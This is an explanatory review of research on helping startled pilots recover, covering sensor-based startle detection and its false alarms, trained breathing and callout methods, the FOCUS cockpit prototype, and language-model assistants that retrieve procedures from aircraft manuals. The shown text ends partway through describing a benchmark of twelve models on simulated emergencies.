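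At the setting Xu and colleagues examined, their best stress classifier flagged 70 per cent of the unusually stressful manoeuvres, but also 47 per cent of the others. On a typical flight of four manoeuvres, it would flag two, one of them wrongly. Xu and colleagues conclude that this is not good enough for use in flight, and suggest that instructors use the results to prompt discussion after landing.

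Physiological readings vary from person to person, so it is hard to build one detector for everyone. Xu and colleagues adjusted for this by comparing each reading with the same pilot's readings over the whole session, but a detector in flight cannot use data from later in the flight. It could learn each pilot's normal range in advance, but Basavaraju and colleagues note that pilots have little time to provide training data. In recordings of 18 people, they found no significant difference between classifiers trained on the same person and classifiers trained on others. This is encouraging, but 18 people are too few to rule out a difference that would matter in practice. Prajod, Mahesh and André also warn that stress detectors developed on one set of recordings may do poorly on data from other devices and conditions.

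Movement and heat cause further errors. In the Cessna study, the heart signal was usable in 91 per cent of windows overall but in only 87 per cent during take-off, when an engine failure leaves the least time to react. Chowdhury, Vhaduri and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Multimodal Pilot Stress and Fatigue During Flight Sessions*, put wrist sensors on four student pilots. One pilot's skin-conductance signal went flat partway through, possibly because the electrodes lost contact with the skin. Another pilot, who flew in warm weather and practised engine failures, reached a heart rate of 149 beats a minute, 57 above that pilot's average. Skin conductance peaked during demanding phases such as the drills, but also after the flight, when two of the pilots pushed their aircraft back into its parking spot. Holding the rudder against a failed engine also takes physical effort, which a detector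 could misclassify as startle.

The sensors must also be practical to wear. In the Cessna study, the chest strap cost about $90 and the wristband about $300, and both fitted easily under normal equipment. Brain sensors are harder to use. In NASA's *Human Contributions to Safety Data Testbed Flight Simulation Study*, airline pilots wore nine electrodes on the scalp with conductive cream. The consent forms, briefing and fitting took about an hour, a delay few airlines would accept before every flight.

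### Why a rare event produces so many false alarms

Pilots are so seldom startled that even a much better detector would produce mostly false alarms. As an illustration, suppose that a detector checks the pilot every three seconds and has a sensitivity and a specificity of 89 per cent, close to the accuracy Sharma and colleagues reported for distinguishing startle from baseline. Suppose also that its errors are independent from one check to the next.

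A two-hour flight contains 2,400 three-second windows. If the detector wrongly raises the alarm in 11 per cent of them, it produces 264 false alarms, or about one every 27 seconds. If the pilot is startled once in 100 flights, those flights would produce about 26,400 false alarms and, on average, 0.89 true ones, so only about one alarm in 30,000 would be real.

The rate assumed here, one startle per 100 flights, may well be too high. *Quantifying Startle and Surprise* (Chen, 2025) cites a survey in which 200 airline pilots reported an average of three automation surprises (times the automation did something they had not expected) per pilot per year. For a pilot who makes 300 flights a year, that is one surprise per 100 flights. *Startle And Surprise On The Flight Deck* (Rivera, Talone et al., 2014) found that surprise was more common than startle in voluntary incident reports. If startles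 are rarer than assumed, the share of alarms that are real is even lower.

The software could wait for three positive windows in a row. If the errors were independent, this would reduce false alarms to about three per flight, but help would come nine seconds after the startle began and the detector would miss about 30 per cent of startles. In practice, waiting would probably prevent fewer false alarms than this, because a pilot who is hot or working hard is likely to set off several in a row.

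A better solution is to check for startle only after an aircraft event, such as an alert or an unexpected autopilot disconnection. The table assumes that startle always follows such an event and that the detector checks one time window after each event.

| When the detector checks | Checks in 100 flights | False alarms | True alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every three seconds | 240,000 | 26,400 | 0.89 | 1 in 30,000 |
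| After an aircraft event, one event per flight | 100 | 10.9 | 0.89 | 1 in 13 |
| After an aircraft event, one event per ten flights | 10 | 1.0 | 0.89 | About 1 in 2 |

The improvement comes almost entirely from checking less often. The detector is no better, and it might even be worse just after an alert. A pilot who isn't startled may still have a racing heart then, as Landman and colleagues' pilots did in the stall they expected. A detector with 89 per cent specificity among people doing routine tasks would therefore probably have lower specificity just after an autopilot disconnection.

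### What should trigger the assistant?

An assistant could start helping in response to the pilot's bodily signals, the aircraft's state or a request from the pilot. Bodily signals are the most direct evidence of startle and could reveal it when the aircraft's systems cannot. But an assistant relying on them would miss pilots whose sensors have slipped or whose bodies react only slightly. It would also miss a pilot who is calm but mistaken, such as one who trusts a believable but false display.

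The aircraft's state is easier to measure. Autopilot disconnections and alerts are already electronic signals, so a fixed rule can respond to them immediately. But such a rule misses startling events that leave the aircraft undamaged, such as the lightning strike that startled the pilots in Chen and colleagues' simulator more than any of the failures did. It also misses many surprises. In the survey that Chen cites, pilots discovered 89 per cent of the automation surprises themselves, often after the flight had already been affected, which suggests that alerts seldom accompanied them. An alert also does not show whether the pilot is startled or coping well.

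Pilots could ask the assistant for help with a button or a spoken request, which would need no sensors on the body and would produce few false alarms. But the pilots who most need help may be the least able to ask for it. The French Bee copilot who stopped responding near Orly would probably not have pressed a button. Pilots who don't realise they are impaired wouldn't either, although the other pilot could make the request for them.

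These triggers miss different things, so it makes sense to combine them. According to *The cockpits of the future are at the heart of research*, an article from the French aerospace engineering school ISAE-SUPAERO, FOCUS uses data from both the pilot and the aircraft to identify startle, although the researchers simulated the detection when pilots tried the prototype. A simpler assistant could offer brief help after every serious alert, whether or not the pilot was startled, and let the pilot ignore it. Researchers would need to show that body sensors improve on this enough to justify their errors, cost and intrusion, but they have not yet made that comparison.

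The accuracy the detector needs also depends on what it triggers, since pilots could tolerate far more false alarms if each one turned on a soft light than if it made an assistant take the controls.

### Who may see the data

Body sensors that detect startle also continuously record how a pilot's heart and skin respond at work. Pilots need a medical certificate to keep flying, so they might reasonably worry that a doctor would find a heart problem in the recordings. They might also worry that a manager would treat a stressful landing as a sign of weakness.

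In *Comparative analysis of machine-learning methods for prediction of pilot performance*, Gambiraža, Popović and colleagues (2026) measured fifteen military cadets' reactions to startling sounds, physical recovery from stress, and performance on tests of attention and memory. They used these results to predict how accurately each cadet would control the aircraft's pitch in a simulator with sudden gusts and thunder. The best model's predictions of pitch error were off by about two degrees on average and correlated with the actual errors at about 0.75. Fifteen people are too few to make this a dependable test, but the researchers think it could help in selecting pilots and monitoring whether they are ready to fly.

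Xu and colleagues take a stricter view, calling for informed consent, limits on who can access the data, rules on how long to keep it, and an explicit ban on using it for licensing decisions. They also say nobody should use a classifier's output for grading or discipline. Consent is harder to guarantee in an airline than in an experiment, because employees may feel unable to refuse.

An assistant that only needs to detect startle during a flight could process the signals on board and delete them after landing. Deleting them would protect pilots, but engineers need the data to find out why the detector raised false alarms, and investigators might want it after an accident. Airlines and regulators would have to settle who can keep the recordings, and for what purpose, before pilots start wearing the sensors, because pilots who don't trust the arrangement can leave them off.

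## Helping the pilot recover: trained methods and the FOCUS prototype

Some airlines already teach their pilots to recover from a startle without any equipment. EU rules require training on startle and surprise. The regulator, EASA, paid to develop a method for this but offers it to airlines only as inspiration (Masson, 2026, *Startle and Surprise Effect Management*). FOCUS borrows its breathing exercise from such methods, and an assistant of this kind has to improve on them to justify its cost.

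### Unload-Roll-Power

The method came from the Netherlands Aerospace Centre and KLM. KLM's pilots already used the words "unload, roll, power" for recovering from an upset, in which the aircraft has pitched or banked far outside its normal range. They push the nose down to take load off the wings, roll the wings level and adjust the power. EASA's *Startle Effect Management* (2018) describes how the researchers gave each word a second meaning for a "mental upset".

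To unload, pilots press their backs into the seat, which moves them away from whatever has caught their attention. They breathe in deeply through the nose and slowly out through the mouth, tense their thigh muscles, and relax their arms and shoulders. Each pilot then addresses the other by name, asks an open question, and listens to how the answer sounds. If there is no answer, a light push on the shoulder may help.

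In the roll step, each pilot says aloud what they see, hear, feel and smell before either of them names a cause. After an engine failure, one might say that the fan speed reads zero on one engine and 98 per cent on the other. In the power step, the pilots look ahead to the next threats and check their reasoning by asking whether any information is missing or conflicting and whether their assumptions are correct.

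The researchers wanted pilots to relax by doing something, because they thought that telling an agitated person to do nothing would fail. Checking on a colleague also takes up a few seconds in which a pilot might otherwise act hastily. But pilots have to postpone the method if the aircraft is out of control or they are in immediate danger, as when the cabin suddenly loses pressure.

In 2016, 44 KLM pilots volunteered to learn the method (EASA's summary says 40). Half had experience as instructors. The training took about three hours, split between a classroom and a simulator. Only some pilots flew a test before any training, so the full comparison includes 19 people. The totals in the table vary because some video was unusable.

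| What the pilot did | Before training | After the classroom | After the simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stayed calm | 17 of 19 | 17 of 19 | 15 of 19 |
| Called out observations before interpreting them | 8 of 19 | 13 of 19 | 16 of 19 |
| Checked on the other pilot | 4 of 19 | 11 of 19 | 13 of 19 |
| Breathed deeply, as taught | 0 of 17 | 11 of 17 | 11 of 15 |
| Moved back in the seat | 0 of 16 | 8 of 16 | 8 of 15 |

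EASA reports a statistically significant improvement only in calling out observations. By the published counts, improvements in the last three behaviours in the table would also be significant on the same test, so the report seems to understate them. The larger problem is that the pilots had just learned all four behaviours. The increase shows that three hours is enough to teach the method, but not that pilots flew or decided better because of it. Staying calm, the only item in the table that describes the pilots' state, did not improve.

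The three tests also used different failures. First the main displays went blank, then the cabin lost pressure as an engine broke up, and finally lightning froze the panel that controls the autopilot. No group flew all three without training, so some of the changes may be due to differences between the failures rather than the training. Pilots who moved back in their seats were more likely to call out their observations, which EASA took as a sign that moving back helped. But pilots who were keen to follow the training may have done both.

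The habit also faded quickly. Among all the pilots with usable video, 24 breathed as taught in the test after the classroom session and only 18 in the last one. Many struggled to pick the right moment to unload, because they had to suppress years of practice in assessing a failure at once. When the training ended, 28 of the 44 said they would use the method in future. Two months later, 18 pilots answered a questionnaire. Half had experienced a startle or surprise since the training, but only one had used the method to deal with it. Seven had used it in other circumstances and found it calming.

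### COOL and Aviate-Breathe-Check

COOL stands for calm down, observe, outline and lead. The pilot takes a deep breath, sits upright and relaxes, then reads out the basic instruments and anything unusual, suggests a cause, and makes a plan. In *Testing the Applicability of a Checklist-Based Startle Management Method in the Simulator*, Landman, van Middelaar and colleagues taught the method to twelve airline pilots. Each pilot then flew a simulated light twin-propeller aircraft alone through four failures.

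In one of the failures, a bird strike set off a false stall warning. Using the method, one pilot took a breath, read out a speed of 97 knots and a pitch of 12 degrees, checked the engines, and concluded that the aircraft was not stalling. Across the four failures, the pilots completed every step in about 90 per cent of cases. They gave the method a median usefulness rating of 4 out of 5 in three of the failures and 3 in the other. However, the researchers had encouraged them to use it, and the paper does not compare them with pilots who had not learned it.

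The failure with the lower rating shows how the method can go wrong. Just after take-off, heavy cargo slid towards the tail and the nose pitched up violently. The pitch went past 20 degrees for eight of the pilots. Five of those eight started reading out their instruments before they had brought the nose down, although the researchers had told them that flying the aircraft came first. One pilot thought the situation was too urgent for the method. Commenting on COOL as a whole, pilots complained that it was too long, that it slowed them down or interfered with thinking, and that it might be too distracting in a more complex cockpit.

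Landman and colleagues suggest dropping the last two steps and having pilots say "airspeed is okay" instead of reading out the number. In a two-pilot crew, both pilots could calm down and the pilot monitoring could do the observing.

Piras (2022), in *Training Startle and Surprise Management On The Flight Deck*, tested a shorter method called Aviate-Breathe-Check. The pilot first gets the aircraft under control, then takes a breath, and only then looks into what has gone wrong. Thirteen airline pilots learned the method, and a control group of twelve others flew the same scenarios. After sudden upsets, pilots used it more often than those in the earlier experiment had used COOL, but it had no significant effect on their flying performance, stress or mental effort.

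That result doesn't rule out a benefit. With groups of twelve and thirteen, an experiment can reliably detect only a difference somewhat larger than one standard deviation, the usual measure of how much individuals vary, so this one could easily have missed a smaller but worthwhile improvement. Other pilots seem willing to try the method. In *Startle and surprise in helicopter operations*, a survey of helicopter pilots, 90 per cent were open to it, although only 1 per cent had learned any breathing technique. Their main worry was not having time for it in a critical situation.

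The clearest improvement in flying came from a method with no breathing step. *Training for Startle* (Jackman, 2017) reports the results of a simulator study in which Mike Gillen, a Boeing 737 captain at United Airlines, tested 40 two-pilot crews. About half the crews had a briefing and an hour's practice with a set of callouts: pitch to the horizon, power to 80 per cent, wings level, then analyse what is wrong. Some crews flew a scenario like that of Air France 447, with iced airspeed probes, and the others had a landing-gear warning on approach with limited fuel. Scores ran from 1, for losing the aircraft, to 5, and a 3 met the FAA's standard for airline pilots.

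The trained crews averaged 3.72 in the first scenario and 3.70 in the second, compared with 2.67 and 2.60 for the untrained crews. These are large differences, although every crew eventually recovered. But the trained crews had spent an extra hour in the simulator, and their callouts were partly instructions for flying the aircraft. They may have flown better because they knew what to do with the controls, whether or not they recovered from the startle faster. If so, a startled pilot might gain more from a reminder about pitch and power than from one about breathing.

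### The Reset Method in airline service

Pilots at a major European airline have used a version of Unload-Roll-Power on real flights since 2017. In this Reset Method, the pilot announces a reset, sits back, breathes slowly, tenses and relaxes the shoulders and arms, and checks on the other pilot. The crew then call out everything they observe before drawing conclusions. Halldale's *First Look*, written by the researchers who studied the method, reports that the airline includes it in its manuals but does not make it compulsory. Pilots use the method after they have protected themselves and secured the flight path. If the cabin loses pressure, for example, they first put on their oxygen masks and bring the aircraft under control.

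*Recovery from startle and surprise* (Vlaskamp, Landman and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 239 of the airline's pilots, about nine in ten of whom had experienced startle or surprise. Overall, the pilots felt that the method reduced stress and left them better prepared mentally. A smaller study by Vlaskamp, Landman and colleagues, *Airline Pilots' Perceived Operational Benefit of a Startle and Surprise Management Method*, interviewed ten pilots, seven of them instructors. These pilots most valued checking on their colleague, and hardly any of them tensed and relaxed their muscles. One had asked the other pilot how he was and learned that he was badly startled and blamed himself for the whole event. The interviewee also said that after a reset the crew noticed a warning light they had missed.

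When pilots didn't use the method, it was often because they felt an urge to act quickly. "I acted immediately and forgot to think," one of them said. Some couldn't see how to fit it into an upset or an emergency landing, and others found it hard to admit that they were startled. The method is hardest to use in the situations where it would help most, which Vlaskamp and colleagues call the startle paradox.

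These are the only results from real flights, but they are the opinions of pilots whose airline had taught them the method, and the pilots' memories may be inaccurate. Several of those interviewed described being unsettled by a surprise, then said they hadn't used the method because they weren't really surprised. The results show that pilots like the method and roughly when they forget it, but not whether crews who use it handle emergencies better.

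The startle paradox is the best argument for an assistant, because a pilot who is too startled to remember the exercise might still follow it if the assistant starts it automatically.

### How FOCUS works

In *FOCUS*, Duchevet, Vo and colleagues describe the assistant they built for this purpose, the Flight Operational Companion for Unexpected Situations. They designed it for a pilot flying alone, who has no colleague to check on them and so loses the step that the airline pilots valued most. FOCUS does not directly replace that step, but its display of the pilot's heart rate is meant to make them more aware of their own condition.

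When FOCUS starts, an icon of two people supporting each other appears on the main displays for half a second. Two signals meant to calm the pilot follow. A green glow around the edges of the screens and a green light in the cockpit brighten when the pilot should breathe in and dim when they should breathe out, at a rate of six breaths a minute. Meanwhile, a device on the wrist vibrates 60 times a minute to imitate a heartbeat. Duchevet and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which a simulated heartbeat at this rate made people feel less anxious, or lowered their heart rate after physical effort. However, recovering from exercise is very different from flying a damaged aircraft, so those results may not apply in an emergency.

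FOCUS also directs the pilot's attention. An eye tracker follows the pilot's gaze, and if the pilot goes too long without checking a reading such as speed or altitude, a coloured box appears around it. The box disappears when the pilot looks there. A tablet beside the pilot shows an overall awareness score and a small picture of the main flight display, with the areas that need checking highlighted. The pilot can use the tablet to start or stop either function, or to cancel help that started automatically.

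### The awareness score

The software calculates a separate score for each reading. The score falls while the pilot looks elsewhere, and the speed of the fall depends on how important the reading is and how fast it is changing. When the score drops below a threshold, the box appears as a caution. If the score keeps falling, the caution becomes a warning, with a red box. Duchevet and colleagues describe the calculation in words and do not give a formula, so the formula and numbers in this example are invented:

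score = 100 − (importance × rate of change × seconds since the pilot last looked)

Suppose the caution appears below 60 and the warning below 30. After a loud bang, a pilot spends twelve seconds studying the engine display while the aircraft climbs and loses speed.

| Reading | Importance | Rate of change | Points lost per second | Score after 12 seconds | Box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airspeed, falling fast | 4 | 2 | 8 | 4 | Warning |
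| Altitude, rising | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 46 | Caution |
| Heading, steady | 2 | 1 | 2 | 76 | None |

The airspeed caution would appear after five seconds and the warning just before nine. If the speed were steady, with a rate of change of 1, the score would still be 52 after twelve seconds, and the pilot would see only a caution. One glance at the airspeed restores the score to 100 and removes the box.

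The assistant is useful in this example because the pilot has missed a dangerous loss of speed. But situation awareness means knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. The score measures only whether the pilot has recently looked at a reading, and Duchevet and colleagues say they aimed to support perception, the first level of awareness. A pilot who glances at the airspeed without taking it in still gets a full score. In the crash of the CRJ200 over Sweden, a pilot staring at the false display would have kept a high score for the readings that were wrong.

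The score can also penalise a pilot for concentrating. If the autopilot is flying, the pilot may be right to spend twelve seconds working out which engine has failed, but two boxes still appear. The whole calculation depends on the eye tracker. If it fails to detect the pilot's glances at the heading, a caution appears after twenty seconds and a warning after thirty-five, and the pilot can't remove the box by looking at it.

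### Five pilots in a simulator

Duchevet and colleagues tried FOCUS with five professional pilots in an A320 simulator. Four were qualified on the A320 and one on a Boeing. After about twenty minutes of practice, each flew alone, although the A320 cockpit is designed for two pilots. The startle detector did not exist yet, so an experimenter simulated it.

In one scenario, lightning struck the aircraft on its final approach with a loud bang and an intense flash, and the resulting electrical problems disconnected the automation. In the other, cargo broke loose shortly after take-off and the nose pitched up. All five pilots flew the first, but only three flew the second because some sessions ran out of time. On a scale from 1 to 10, the pilots rated the lightning strike at 7.0 for startle and 7.6 for surprise on average, compared with 3.7 and 5 for the cargo shift.

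The pilots liked the attention cues best, rating them 3.85 out of 5 on average. One had missed a change in speed and was glad of the prompt. Another said he would have checked the right readings anyway, but the boxes saved him time. A third suggested the cues could help pilots in unfamiliar aircraft.

The breathing light was less successful. It reminded one pilot to breathe deeply, but several said they were too busy with the failed automation to follow it. "You need availability to focus on your cardiac rhythm," one said. Another pilot began to match his breathing to the light only during its last cycle. None of the pilots noticed the wrist vibration, though all had felt it during practice, and none found the heart-rate display useful. Four of the five never looked at the tablet during the exercises. FOCUS was built to counter startle and surprise, but overall the pilots were unsure whether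 it helped.

The boxes also caused problems. When pilots had not looked at all of their instruments, red boxes accumulated on the main flight display until the pilots no longer knew where to look first. The eye tracker also repeatedly failed to register glances at the heading and at the localizer deviation, which shows whether the aircraft is lined up with the runway, so red boxes stayed around both while the pilots were looking straight at them. A pilot trying to land by hand after a lightning strike needs to see those two readings clearly and has no time to work out why they are still marked as unchecked.

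Duchevet and colleagues got a working prototype of FOCUS into a realistic simulator, and the trial exposed faults that they could fix. They call the study a successful integration of the assistant into a cockpit. But nobody flew without FOCUS for comparison, so the trial can't show whether it calmed the pilots or helped them fly. The researchers accept that five people are too few for statistics.

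There is little later evidence. According to CORDIS, HAIKU had completed a first round of validation for all six of its use cases by February 2024, and the project's deliverables include a report on a second round. But in their 2025 review of cockpit assistants, Causse and colleagues, who include three of FOCUS's designers, describe only one evaluation of FOCUS, the one with five pilots. Automatic startle detection was still only planned. They call the pilots' feedback positive and omit the doubts about startle, so their account is more favorable than the original paper.

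### When guidance becomes another task

An exercise that calms a resting person may burden someone who is struggling to control an aircraft, because following a light adds another task. The five pilots' complaint that they had no attention to spare fits Chen and colleagues' simulator study, in which handling a failure seemed to slow pilots more than the startle did.

Paced breathing also comes too late to help with the pilot's first clumsy control movements. One breath at FOCUS's pace takes ten seconds, and by then the students in Thackray and Touchstone's experiment were steering normally again. Paced breathing could still help with the longer stress response, once the aircraft is stable and perhaps after the pilot has engaged the autopilot.

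The trained methods have moved towards this order, and both Aviate-Breathe-Check and the Reset Method put control of the aircraft before breathing. The COOL experiment showed why telling pilots to do this may not be enough. According to Causse and colleagues, FOCUS is supposed to work on breathing and attention at the same time. It could instead start with the flight path and turn on the light only when pitch, bank and speed have settled. An assistant has an advantage over a memorised method here, because the aircraft's data can show whether the upset is over. The pilot would not have to judge the right moment, which many of the trained pilots struggled to do.

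The wrist vibration doesn't need the pilot's attention. One of the pilots hadn't noticed it and saw that as a strength, since it added nothing to his workload. That is reasonable if the vibration works unnoticed, but it may also do nothing. The researchers could test this fairly easily by comparing the heart rates of pilots wearing the device switched on with those of pilots wearing it switched off.

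The obvious remedy for the boxes is to show fewer of them. The Flight Eye Tracking Assistant's spoken reminders had the same weakness, because they came even when the neglected reading was fine. According to Causse and colleagues, Schwerd and Schulte added flight data to this kind of assistant in 2024 so that it could determine whether a lapse of attention mattered. This substantially reduced unnecessary alerts, while the software still detected genuine lapses. HARVIS, another assistant from the Toulouse group, prompts the pilot about a neglected reading only if that reading is also abnormal. With a rule like this, the altitude caution in the invented example would not appear while the aircraft was climbing normally, and the pilot would see only the box around the airspeed.

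An assistant that waits for an abnormal reading can't encourage the regular scanning that lets a pilot notice a trend before a reading becomes abnormal. In the first half-minute after a bang, though, the pilot probably benefits more from one urgent cue than from a complete set.

*A Pilot Study*, by Arnold, Robertson and colleagues, tested a different kind of assistant, and its results support using alerts sparingly. The study recreated fatal accidents in a simulated evaluation with 23 pilots. A simple assistant that gave proactive but sparing alerts dramatically improved safety. However, a naive version could increase the number of fatal accidents because its large language model, an AI system trained on text, sometimes produced false information. The errors in FOCUS's red boxes had a different cause, but in both cases a pilot under pressure had to deal with a wrong prompt that was presented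 as certain.

### What a controlled trial would have to measure

To find out whether FOCUS helps, researchers would have to compare pilots who face the same failure with and without it. They would also need to test the light, the vibration and the boxes separately, because a benefit from the boxes could hide the harm done by a distracting light, or the reverse. Another group should use a trained method such as Aviate-Breathe-Check, because an airline could adopt that instead for the price of some simulator time.

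Another group could see boxes around randomly chosen readings. If these pilots did as well as those with the real boxes, the benefit would come from being prompted to look around, and the awareness score would be unnecessary. Such a comparison is feasible. Causse and colleagues describe a test of AdaptiveCoPilot, an assistant that adjusts its guidance to measurements of brain activity. Eight licensed pilots used the adaptive guidance, randomised guidance and a baseline version. The adaptive guidance shortened their task times, but they were carrying out preflight procedures in virtual reality and had not been startled.

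Such experiments need many pilots because a given failure surprises each pilot only once. A pilot who has already met the shifting cargo will half expect it the next time. Researchers can assign a different group to each condition, or have every pilot fly with and without the assistant, using different failures and varying the order. With separate groups, they would need about 64 pilots in each for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation, by the usual statistical conventions. About 17 in each would be enough to detect a difference of a full standard deviation. Since few research groups can recruit hundreds of airline pilots, they would probably have to start with the function that looks most promising on present evidence, the boxes.

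The main measure should be how well the pilots fly and decide. The simulator can record how long a pilot takes to make the first correct control movement, how far speed and pitch stray, and how many wrong switches the pilot touches. Researchers can also measure how long the pilot takes to identify the failure correctly. Gaze is a poor main measure for this assistant because the boxes are meant to attract the pilot's eyes. Pilots could look at the airspeed more often because of the boxes without understanding the situation any better.

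The trial should measure breathing and heart rate to test whether paced breathing explains any faster recovery. If pilots recover faster but never breathe in time with the light, something else must have helped them. A simple extra task, like the spoken digits that Chen and colleagues used, would show whether the guidance leaves pilots with more or less spare attention. Questionnaires can add the pilots' own view, but the trial shouldn't rely on them. In the KLM study, pilots rated the training 8.3 out of 10, but hardly any of them then used the method when something surprised them.

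The trial would also have to include the assistant's mistakes. Startle detectors are likely to raise many false alarms, so some pilots should see the green light and the boxes when nothing has startled them, including during a difficult but routine landing. Others should get the help ten seconds late, or with an eye tracker that misses some of their glances. A fairly crude detector will do if false alarms barely affect pilots, but if they make a normal landing worse, FOCUS needs a much better detector than anyone has yet demonstrated in flight.

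## Diagnosing the failure and finding the right procedure

FOCUS shows pilots where to look, but they must still work out what has failed and which procedure to follow. That is often easy, because the alerting system names the fault and many aircraft then display the matching checklist. It is harder when the symptoms fit several faults, when there is no alert, or when so many alerts arrive together that the crew can't tell which fault caused the others. Arnold and colleagues count Air France 447 and Qantas Flight 32 among the accidents in which cascading alerts overwhelmed experienced pilots. Stress may also impair rare tasks, such as finding the root cause of multiple failures, more than common ones, according to *Line pilot performance of memory items*.

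Several research groups are trying to use large language models, which can answer questions in ordinary language and operate software tools, to help pilots diagnose failures and find the right procedure. A language model can respond to a combination of faults that no checklist author foresaw. But it can also produce a false statement (a "hallucination") in the same confident style as a true one. The usual remedy is retrieval, in which software looks up passages in approved documents and gives them to the model before it answers.

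### How LeRAAT answers a pilot

*LeRAAT* (Schlichting, Rasmussen and colleagues, 2025) describes an advisory assistant built at Stanford University for a simulated Airbus A320neo. In one of the paper's two test scenarios, a master warning comes on and two hydraulic pumps fail while the aircraft is on final approach to Seattle in poor weather.

Until then, LeRAAT only monitors the aircraft's alerts. It responds to a master warning, a master caution or a question from the pilot. The suspected fuel leak in the other scenario triggered no alert, so the pilot had to notice that the two wing tanks held different amounts of fuel and ask LeRAAT for help.

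LeRAAT collects the flight data and all the ECAM messages, and adds the runways and weather at nearby airports. If a sensor gives a believable but false reading, as on the CRJ200 over Sweden, the advice will be based on false data. Missing information can do as much harm. The pilots who tried LeRAAT wanted it to include more detail on runway directions, as well as the official notices that tell crews about hazards and closures. Without those notices, it could recommend a runway that closed that morning.

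Next, the software uses the data to search the aircraft's manuals. Schlichting and colleagues had already cut the manuals into short, overlapping chunks and used a second model to turn each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The software turns the query into an embedding too, and picks the ten chunks whose embeddings are closest to it. A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

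similarity = (q · p) / (|q| × |p|)

Here q is the query's list of numbers and p is the passage's. The numerator multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results, and the denominator corrects for the size of the numbers. The closest possible match scores 1.

Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers or more, but an invented example with two shows how a search can fail to distinguish similar procedures. Suppose the query about the hydraulic pumps is (0.8, 0.6). A passage on losing two hydraulic systems, at (0.6, 0.8), scores 0.96, and a passage on losing only one, at (0.96, 0.28), scores 0.94. The scores are nearly equal, although the crew needs one procedure and could be misled by the other. Manuals contain many passages that differ only in a number, an aircraft variant or the word "not".

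Splitting a manual into chunks can also separate an instruction from its condition. In the handbook for the Cessna 172S, a light aircraft, the steps for restoring electrical power after a fire come under a heading that limits them to cases where the fire is out and the flight needs the power. If a chunk began just below this heading, the model would receive the steps for switching the power back on without these conditions. Overlapping the chunks makes this less likely.

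The software then sends the flight data, the ten chunks and the airport information to the language model and instructs it to be concise. LeRAAT used OpenAI's GPT-4o, which newer models now outperform. At this stage the model can misread a passage, mix two procedures, or add a step that isn't in the manual.

In the Seattle scenario, LeRAAT advised the pilot to continue and land, because more systems could fail if the flight went on. The advice appeared as text in a window, with longer answers split into pages. A pilot on final approach has little time to read or type, and all three professional pilots who tried LeRAAT said it should use speech. Schlichting and colleagues noticed that pilots who followed the advice resolved the situation faster than those who didn't. With only three pilots, this could easily be chance, and faster decisions aren't necessarily better.

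### Wrong answers despite the right documents

Giving a model good information improves its answers but doesn't stop it from inventing things. In *An Intelligent Fault Diagnosis Method for General Aviation Aircraft* (2026), a language model wrote reports on engine faults that a separate classifier had identified. When the researchers gave the model an engineering analysis of how such faults develop, its reports covered 71 per cent of the expected chain of causes, up from 34 per cent. The rate of hallucinations fell by only a fifth. Most hallucinations were references to sensors outside the evidence the model was given. The reports also nearly always agreed with the classifier, so if the classifier picked the wrong fault, the model would probably write a convincing explanation of it.

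An assistant can also misread the flight data. *Hand by Hand* (2025) reports that GPT-4o correctly judged the state of a flight and the action it required 93.2 per cent of the time, and 92.8 per cent of the time in abnormal conditions. An assistant has to make many such judgements in an emergency, and if its errors were independent, it would get ten in a row right only about half the time.

In Arnold and colleagues' simulator study, two pilots crashed after an AI assistant gave them the wrong flap setting for takeoff. Eleven of the study's pilots had a retrieval assistant built on Claude 3 Opus, a language model from 2024. They had to take off from a mountain airport in a fully loaded light aircraft on a very hot day. Most training aircraft take off better with a little flap, but in these conditions the flaps should have been up, which the pilots could have worked out from the aircraft's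 419-page handbook. The assistant gave the two pilots who consulted it during this scenario the answer for a typical training aircraft, although the correct handbook was among the documents it could search.

The study doesn't establish whether the search missed the right passage or the model failed to use it. The documents also included flying videos from YouTube, some of which may have been about other aircraft. The wrong answer can't explain all the crashes, because by the published percentages, five of the nine pilots who didn't use the assistant also crashed. But it matched what most of the pilots already wrongly believed, so it would have given a doubtful pilot a reason not to open the handbook.

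The other nine had stopped using the assistant after the previous scenario, in which the engine lost some of its power during take-off. The only sign was an engine speed of 2,500 revolutions per minute instead of at least 2,650. All eleven pilots took off and crashed. The assistant answered questions, but pilots who don't suspect a fault don't ask about it. The rival assistant gives warnings without being asked, and 80 per cent of the pilots who had it avoided the crash. Arnold and colleagues had designed it to draw on reports of past accidents and then tested it on recreated accidents, so the test probably favoured it. Even so, the result shows the advantage of unprompted warnings.

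### The Learjet trial

The laboratory behind LeRAAT has also tested a retrieval assistant in a real aircraft with the US Air Force Test Pilot School. Stanford Report's *Stanford researchers and Air Force partner to test AI copilots* describes an iPad that, when a pilot spots something like a warning light, searches manuals and checklists and returns guidance within seconds. The researchers used a moving simulator to test cascading failures that would be too dangerous in flight. Separately, 24 pilots from the school flew a Learjet 25, a small business jet, through two custom scenarios, once without the assistant and once with it. FlightGlobal describes the pilots as students.

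The researchers wanted to measure how the assistant affected workload, decisions, and the diagnosis of failures that are hard to interpret. In January 2026 they were still analysing the results and planned to publish a paper. They don't appear to have published any measurements since, so nobody outside the project can tell whether the assistant helped.

The value of the results will depend on details that neither article gives, such as whether the researchers varied the order of the flights and used a different failure for each. Even if they did, trainee test pilots who know that a failure is coming are unlikely to be badly startled, so a good result might not carry over to a less experienced pilot facing an unexpected failure.

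Companies are already moving towards operational use. Beacon AI, a Californian start-up, flew its assistant Murdock for 20 hours aboard three Air Force refuelling tankers in August and September 2026. Anews' *US Air Force tests AI-powered pilot assistant aboard military aircraft* (2026) repeats the company's description of the flights as a significant step, but gives no figures for the assistant's accuracy or usefulness. Airbus signed an agreement with the French firm Mistral AI in May, and Aviation Week's *Airbus' Link With Mistral AI Targets Documentation, Pilot Assistance* (2026) reports that documentation and pilot assistance are the first targets.

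### Twelve models in a simulated cockpit

*AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides more detailed measurements, from tests of twelve language models on 73 emergency tasks in two light aircraft, the single-engine Cessna 172S and the twin-engine Piper PA-44. The model acts as pilot monitoring. An imaginary captain, who is flying, describes the situation in a message and then takes no further part. The model can read instruments, move switches and levers, and look up information such as weather and regulations. It must declare when the procedure is complete.

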